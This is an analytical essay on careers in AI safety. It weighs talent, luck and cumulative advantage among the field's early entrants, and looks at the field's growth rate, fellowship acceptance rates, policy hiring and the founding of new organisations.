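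A proper test could start with the staff who worked on language models at Google and OpenAI in 2018 and compare those who had already worked on safety with those who had not. If both groups now hold senior posts in AI equally often, early interest in safety added nothing to the advantage of being early to language models. The same study could use the 2016 workshop list to check whether participants who moved to language models did better than those who stayed with theory. It would need to count posts in AI companies and posts in safety research separately, because a person can be very successful in one and unknown in the other.

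The credit for RLHF also looks somewhat like the Matthew effect. Patel says that Christiano invented it, and henryaj credits him and Amodei. The 2017 paper that made it work with modern neural networks had six authors, including Legg and Leike. Christiano was the first author and may deserve the largest share, but people who shorten the story keep the names that readers already know.

### Good or lucky

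Ngo once thought that the early entrants had simply been lucky to foresee AI progress that most academics missed. He now believes that they were good, and that the best thinkers on the subject are still disproportionately those who were there very early. He concludes that recruiters should look for a few exceptional people instead of bringing in large numbers and hoping that some turn out to be good.

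Some of the people who discussed this with Ngo agreed. One wrote that even the latecomers he most respected hadn't needed persuading to join. This supports Ngo's view of recruitment, but it also implies that excellent people arrived late.

Ngo relies mainly on his own experience of whose conversation and writing are most insightful. This is some evidence, since he has worked with many of the people concerned. But the pioneers he still talks to are the ones who stayed for fifteen years, while the newcomers include everyone who joined last year. He also knows fewer of the newcomers. Both facts would make the pioneers look better even if people of equal ability had joined in every period.

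He offers several explanations, not all of which depend on talent. Blogging was new when the founders began, and it brought scattered people together in a way that nobody can now repeat. Effective altruism may also have changed the kind of person the field attracts. Or the founders may seem brilliant because they created the concepts that everyone else uses, and naturally use them best. This last possibility looks much like cumulative advantage, because a newcomer who thinks just as well in different terms would seem less insightful to colleagues who had learned from the founders.

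In a reply, a slightly later entrant leans towards luck as the explanation. About a dozen people who attended the writer's college between 2017 and 2020 now work full time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges of the same university. A few students probably became interested and persuaded their friends, since it is hard to believe that one college admitted so many more people with the right kind of judgement. The writer allows that people who joined between 2012 and 2016 may have had more independent reasons.

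Social contagion matters because it reduces the number of separate judgements. If fifty friends all decide that AI will be important, and it is, they have made one successful bet between them. If twenty such circles each back a different idea, and each idea has a 5 per cent chance of proving right, there is a 64 per cent chance that the members of at least one circle will look like visionaries, and nobody will be writing about the circles that were wrong.

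Shared networks could also affect who is considered a good thinker. Ngo noticed that many of the people he found most perceptive about politics had links to the same organisation, and wondered whether this reflected his own tastes and contacts. Another critic worries that young people who can't judge the research themselves rely on social cues to decide whom to admire. Theories of status predict this behaviour when quality is hard to assess, and it would favour people who were already admired.

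Outsiders may also have had reasons to stay away. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, who likens one form of suspicion to that felt towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A participant in the discussion with Ngo suspected that original newcomers exist, but that social and financial pressure either keeps them from being heard or pushes them towards mainstream views. Such suspicion or pressure would leave the early entrants with fewer serious rivals, much as outsiders avoided the subfields of star biologists until the stars died.

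Other critics question whether the early entrants were right. One calls the outlook of Yudkowsky and his circle wildly overconfident and probably wrong, and argues that large numbers of ordinary researchers can achieve a great deal on problems where results are easy to check. A critic responding to *the ai people have been right a lot* says that films and novels had already made people familiar with dangerous superintelligent machines. The same critic sees no strong evidence that the movement's direct work has reduced the danger.

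The early entrants to AI safety were right, and most academics wrong, about whether AI would soon become extremely capable. AI systems now prove famous conjectures and break into well-defended networks. But this is only modest evidence that the early entrants were also right about how AI would go wrong or what to do about it.

The earliest entrants also did not see the problem clearly from the start. In an online exchange in 1998, Bostrom, then 25, doubted that a superintelligent system would have to be moral. Yudkowsky, then 19, expected such a system to follow whatever was objectively right, and thought the only way to find out was to try. He later reversed his position and published detailed work on the problem before Bostrom did. This counts in his favour as a thinker, but it also means he entered the field before he held the view that made him famous.

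Talent didn't guarantee entry to the field. One participant in the discussion had worried about an AI takeover since 1994, when he read a Vernor Vinge novel as a first-year student. He assumed that plenty of cleverer people would work on the problem, so he went into cryptography. Vinge, a professor of computer science, had published a well-known essay on the danger in 1993 but apparently never joined the early discussions. The field's founders were mostly students and outsiders. They had less to lose than a professor and were perhaps unusually willing to look foolish, which is a real strength but not the same as being the best thinker.

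### Separating talent, luck and accumulated advantage

Old predictions could help show whether people who entered AI safety early were good forecasters or lucky. The early entrants wrote a great deal before 2016, and much of it is still online with dates attached. Somebody could collect all their checkable forecasts, including the embarrassing ones, and score them against forecasts that other technically trained people made at the same time. Using only the forecasts that people still quote would invalidate the comparison. Good forecasters should have done better on many unrelated questions, while lucky ones should have an ordinary record apart from the one big call on AI progress.

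The college story suggests another test. Some universities assign a share of their students to colleges they did not choose, so whether a student has a friend in AI safety depends partly on chance. Researchers could compare people who joined because of such friends with people who found the field on their own. If both groups do equally well later, then finding the field early and unaided is only weak evidence of talent.

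One way to detect accumulated advantage would be to have experienced researchers rate unpublished work by early and late entrants without knowing who wrote it. If the early entrants' lead disappears, their reputation accounted for much of it. If the lead remains, they may have been better all along, or years of good colleagues and funding may have made them better. The test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

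About 75 applicants reached the final stage of the 2015 competition and 37 won, so a regression discontinuity like the Dutch one could estimate the effect of the grant. The cut-off was not entirely fixed, since Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to a planned budget of about $6 million, which probably allowed more projects to win. A researcher would need the reviewers' scores and the names of the unsuccessful applicants. At least one of them, whose team had proposed work on containing AI systems, wrote publicly about the rejection.

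Even with perfect records, there are too few 2015 finalists to learn much from. If they reached leading posts as often as the Dutch applicants near the funding cutoff became professors, there would be about 10 successes among the winners and 7 among the losers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A large enough sample would require pooling this competition with many later ones, but then most of the applicants would not be early entrants.

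## Whether later entrants to AI safety can still reach senior positions

There are too few early entrants to AI safety to fill most of its senior posts. Only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Suppose 40 people were working on AI safety by the end of 2016, the cut-off for early entry, and 110 of the field's 1,100 posts are now senior. Even if all 40 had stayed and reached senior posts, later entrants would hold the other 70.

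Someone who joins now will compete mainly with people who arrived after 2016. How long a newcomer waits for a senior post depends heavily on how fast the field keeps growing.

### How fast the field is growing

The most detailed count of AI safety staff is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety and used staff pages, LinkedIn and published research to estimate the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. He calls the final figures intuitive guesses. The table compares them with his 2022 count.

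| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, advocacy and other work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese himself quotes lower rates of 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for the rest. He got these by fitting curves to data from 2010 to 2025, including the first ten years, when the field grew slowly. He also assumed that every organisation had always employed its present number of staff, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers count from 2010, when the company started. This inflates the early totals and makes later growth look slower.

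The 40 per cent figure, by contrast, overstates growth. McAleese included more organisations in 2025 than in 2022, and some of the apparent growth comes from counting organisations he had missed the first time. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 people in his table of non-technical groups, nearly three times the 100 he counted at the time. If all the organisations on his lists that existed in 2022 had already had their current staff, the field would have had about 680 people then, and growth since would have averaged only 17 per cent a year. That is too low, because many of these organisations have certainly hired since.

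The true growth rate is probably between 17 and 40 per cent a year, and 25 per cent is a reasonable guess. That is close to the 26 per cent for technical research, where the old and new counts disagree least. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) also puts growth in the number of working researchers at 25 per cent a year. Kidd co-leads MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, and supplied some of McAleese's data, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

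If the field grows by 25 per cent a year and 5 per cent of its people leave each year, the seniority formula implies that a newcomer would take 8.4 years to reach the most senior tenth. The wait would be 11 years at 17 per cent growth and 6 years at 40 per cent. The 5 per cent is an assumption, because nobody has measured how many people leave AI safety each year.

The field may also be much bigger than 1,100 people. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, now have full-time AI safety roles. They can't make up almost the entire field, so either McAleese missed many people or BlueDot counts jobs that he would not. One reader of his analysis thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

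There seems to be no comparable count for 2026, but growth of 25 per cent would have brought McAleese's total to about 1,400 by the autumn. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. She based this on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies, so it probably leaves out most of the non-profits and government bodies on McAleese's lists.

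### Getting a first post

MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. By Kidd's figures, it accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers in summer 2026, an offer rate of 5.7 per cent. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, typically accepts about 3 per cent.

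These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people can apply to several programmes. Someone with a 5 per cent chance at each of ten programmes would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. But the programmes look for similar things, so a few applicants will get several offers and many will get none.

A fellowship does not guarantee a job in AI safety. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows will train in the field in 2026. If the field has 1,400 people, grows by 25 per cent a year and replaces the 5 per cent who leave, it would hire about 420 people that year, or one for every five or six fellows. Fellows' real odds are probably better, since some complete two programmes or return to a PhD, and the field may have more than 1,400 people. But their odds are still far worse than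 those of new computer science PhDs in 1979.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they looked for in candidates. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate directly, or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation. Such endorsements counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use, because professors tend to praise all their students highly.

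In summer 2026, MATS mentors put 19.6 per cent of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation on their ranked lists, compared with 7.2 per cent of other applicants, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Only 250 applicants had such a referee. Some of the gap must come from differences in experience, since people who already know AI safety researchers have often done relevant work.

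These endorsements are less useful for predicting how well people will do once they arrive. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows from an earlier round. Mentors gave those with a referee from the field an average of 7.65 out of 10, and the others 7.31. After accounting for application review scores, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not help predict the mentor's rating. Fellows without one had to impress the selectors in some other way, so similar performance after admission is to be expected and doesn't prove that well-connected applicants got in undeservedly.

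Time already spent on AI safety was a surprisingly weak predictor of whether mentors ranked an applicant. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had been involved for longer than a randomly chosen unranked one about 60 per cent of the time, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Early entrants' contacts may help them, but a few extra years without contacts don't seem to help much at this stage.

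Many rejected applicants are probably about as good as those who get in, which puts them in the position of Merton's forty-first chair. MATS (2026), an unsigned review of several years of admissions, found that applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in fellows' later ratings. Average ratings also hardly changed over four successive rounds. Kidd had written that mentor ratings were consistently rising, so MATS's own figures conflict. If the flat ratings are right, tougher competition has not produced visibly better fellows, although mentors may have raised their expectations.

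The selectors are themselves chosen by people already in the field. Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd's *MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust", in which MATS chooses advisers, advisers help choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows. For the winter of 2024–25, 12 advisers with experience in the field rated 87 prospective mentors. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, and added some with lower scores, partly to offset the advisers' possible biases. This system is sensible when nobody can be an expert on everything, but it favours people whose work resembles that of established researchers.

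Online discussion can also favour established members. Much of the field's debate happens on LessWrong, a forum where readers vote on posts and members accumulate those votes as karma. The forum has traditionally given more weight to votes from members with more karma. If that rule still applies, people who have posted for a decade have more say than newcomers over what others read. The voting rules would then build in a cumulative advantage, though its effect on careers is unknown.

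Early entrants' writing also continues to bring people into the field. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) describes a 2023 survey that asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. Eleven per cent named Yudkowsky's writing and 4 per cent named Bostrom's. Newcomers now have many other ways into the field, including university groups, which 25 per cent named.

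### Technical research

The people MATS interviewed blamed much of the selectivity on a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors properly, so organisations prefer to hire people who need very little supervision. Some larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal headcount limits held them back.

The shortage of supervisors slows the growth that creates senior posts, but people who do get trained can rise quickly. Suppose juniors always take four years to become supervisors, and nobody leaves. If each supervisor trains two juniors at a time, the number of supervisors triples every four years, growing about 32 per cent a year. If each trains only one, the number doubles every four years, growing about 19 per cent a year.

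MATS turns away many would-be mentors, which is odd if the field is short of supervisors. The 87 who applied for the winter of 2024–25 wanted about 223 fellows between them, and MATS expected to have 80. By the winter of 2026 it was accepting only 27 per cent of mentor applicants. So many people may apply because supervising a fellow whom someone else pays for is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. MATS may also have judged that many applicants weren't ready to mentor. Either way, plenty of people seem willing to supervise, but organisations seem to trust too few of them to do it.

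Research has moved away from some of the subjects in which early entrants specialised. On McAleese's list, the groups still working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of rational agents that MIRI pursued, have eight staff in total. The three groups that mainly test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, all date from 2023 and have about 100 staff between them.

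Early entrants also took part in the newer work. METR, for example, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. But someone who started testing models in 2023 was only a few years behind the most experienced people in that speciality, even if others had worked in AI safety for fifteen years. In machine learning, too, a change of methods allowed newcomers to gain on established researchers.

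AI is changing what junior researchers do. Most technical organisations in the MATS interviews still wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing line of research. Over the next two to five years, they expected to need fewer juniors to run experiments and more people with "research taste", the judgement to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. Most also expected demand for people who can create new lines of research to grow within two years.

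The change may come sooner than that. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't cover safety research alone, so it is only a rough guide to the jobs available in AI safety. Still, nearly all of that rise came after the interviews.

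Newcomers could lose the work that earned earlier cohorts their first jobs and developed their judgement. According to the interviews, experienced engineers also get more out of AI tools because they notice when a program is badly designed, while juniors often accept whatever the tool produces. If organisations stop hiring juniors, the field will grow more slowly, and a drop in growth from 25 to 5 per cent would lengthen the wait for a senior post from 8.4 years to 23.

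AI weakens one advantage of being senior, which is having staff to carry out one's ideas. A newcomer with a good idea and enough computing power can now run experiments that used to need a team. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows into its training programme since early 2025, and over 65 per cent have published work from it. Newcomers can evidently still produce research, at least with an experienced mentor and a large company's support.

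In technical research, the lead of people who joined before 2017 is probably shrinking. But established researchers as a whole may well have a growing lead over people applying today, because good judgement is becoming more valuable and the usual way to acquire it is disappearing. Most of those who benefit will have joined in the past ten years.

Researchers who have built a reputation elsewhere may be able to reach senior positions without the usual wait. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a new Anthropic Residency, which pays people who already lead technical work to do research for up to six months. Unknown graduates can't apply, even if their ideas are good.

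### Policy

Policy and other non-technical work has grown faster than technical research, however one calculates the rates from McAleese's figures. Much of the growth has been in government. The UK institute dates from 2023 and has 25 policy staff as well as its technical staff. The European AI Office dates from 2024 and has about 50 people. These bodies have less reason than a small non-profit to care how long a candidate has been in the AI safety community.

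Employers had the most trouble finding people who combined knowledge of policy with direct experience of government. According to the MATS interviews, many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how a legislature differs from an executive. People mostly learn such things on the job, along with how to work with opponents and accept partial victories. A legislative aide with ten years' experience and six months' reading about AI may therefore be more useful than someone who has written about AI risk since 2012.

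Recent American appointments fit this pattern. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports on the first meeting of the US government's Super Intelligence Force. The group commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models, and asked Emil Michael, a former Uber executive rather than a veteran of AI safety, to set up a system for reporting incidents. By then, campaign groups that favour AI safety had also become a major source of election funding, which creates influential roles for people who understand campaigns and fundraising.

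Early entrants keep some important positions in policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI grew out of Bostrom's Oxford institute and has about 40 people, more than any other non-technical group on McAleese's list except the European AI Office. People who started there early could still reach senior posts, and its alumni can recommend one another for jobs elsewhere.

Junior policy posts are no easier to get than technical ones. 80,000 Hours reports that a three-month policy fellowship at IAPS, a think tank, drew thousands of applications in one round. In MATS's summer 2026 round, 3.8 per cent of applicants who chose the policy and strategy track received an offer from the programme, compared with 6.4 per cent of those who chose the experimental research track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the two groups overlap.

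Early entrants probably have a smaller advantage in policy than in technical research, and it is probably shrinking faster, because experience outside AI safety matters so much in policy work. The evidence is thin, though, because MATS interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work, and nobody seems to have counted how many senior policy posts went to early entrants. Government posts can also disappear or change hands after an election, so newcomers who get them may not hold them for long.

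### Founding organisations

Of the 114 entries in McAleese's two lists, 79 are organisations founded after 2020, and these employ about two thirds of the staff. Some organisations appear on both lists, but there must still be dozens of leadership posts that did not exist when the decade began.

Early entrants took some of these posts. Christiano set up the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic, which has more technical safety staff on the list than any other organisation founded after 2020 except the UK institute. The number of new organisations therefore overstates how many opportunities went to newcomers.

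Marius Hobbhahn is one newcomer who rose quickly. According to Bergal's account, he read about AI risk as a student but began safety research only in 2022, alongside a PhD. He joined MATS early in 2023, concluded that nobody was testing models for the kind of deception that worried him, and started Apollo Research, which had about 19 staff by 2025.

Kidd also entered the field late. He became interested in AI safety around 2020, during a physics PhD in Australia, and applied without success to Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He then joined the MATS pilot programme, sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve it, and has co-led MATS since late 2022.

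Bergal chose these stories because she thinks the people in them do valuable work, so the stories can't show how often newcomers succeed. Pivotal's figures are less selective, though they still exclude the applicants it turned down. They are also less flattering, since a handful of its 129 former fellows have founded organisations.

Kidd argues that AI safety should encourage many more founders. He thinks talented founders go elsewhere because the field gives more status to researchers and prolific writers than to people who build organisations, and because funders have sometimes held back growth. A new organisation can recruit and train people whom existing ones have no room for, so he thinks founders multiply the field's capacity. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs such an organisation.

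Kidd's essay drew strong criticism from habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong. He argued that founders need to understand the problem well themselves, because an AI safety non-profit can keep going for years without helping, whereas customers eventually stop paying an ordinary business for a bad product. He thinks the best organisations came from people who also wrote a lot about the problem. He also warned that rapid growth attracts people who learn to impress those selecting them, and said that the typical MATS participant had become worse. Kidd disagreed, and said that he saw little pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards.

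A MATS mentor objected that founders constantly face hard decisions, with nobody to defer to and little feedback when they are wrong. He recommended gaining experience first, and struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd replied that the mentor had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, and had since become one of the most influential people in the field. Apollo also looks like a counterexample, unless a year of safety research makes someone highly experienced.

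The critics are probably right that understanding the problem matters more for a research organisation than for an ordinary start-up. This is a reason to spend a few years preparing, but it doesn't show that someone needed to join before 2017. The critics' point applies less to organisations that mainly run courses or events, though even these can steer people towards the wrong problems.

Some senior posts in this kind of work are hard to fill. When Bergal wrote, Constellation, a large AI safety research centre in Berkeley, was looking for a chief executive. IAPS had thousands of applicants for its fellowship but only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it. MATS (2026) has responded to the shortage by adding a track for founders and field-builders.

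Field-building posts have drawbacks that put people off. 80,000 Hours, which strongly recommends them, concedes that they usually pay less than technical jobs and bring less public recognition, and that moving from research into field-building is easier than moving back. A newcomer may therefore reach a leadership post sooner this way, but with less status than a leading researcher has.

Founders also need money, and a small number of people control much of it. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its 11 members are a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grant-makers, so only about 33 people there decide which AI projects to support. Kidd thinks he would have struggled to make the contacts that helped MATS grow without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22, where he met Holden Karnofsky, an early funder of the field, and many future colleagues. Other founders with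 equally good plans may never get such introductions.

Yoshua Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks before he turned much of his attention to AI safety in 2023. He soon chaired an international scientific report on the subject, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that had about ten technical staff in its first year. Because of his status in machine learning, he could take leading roles at once, ahead of people who had worked on AI safety for a decade. Such arrivals need not block other newcomers. Somebody already in the field might otherwise have chaired the report, but LawZero created new jobs for other people.
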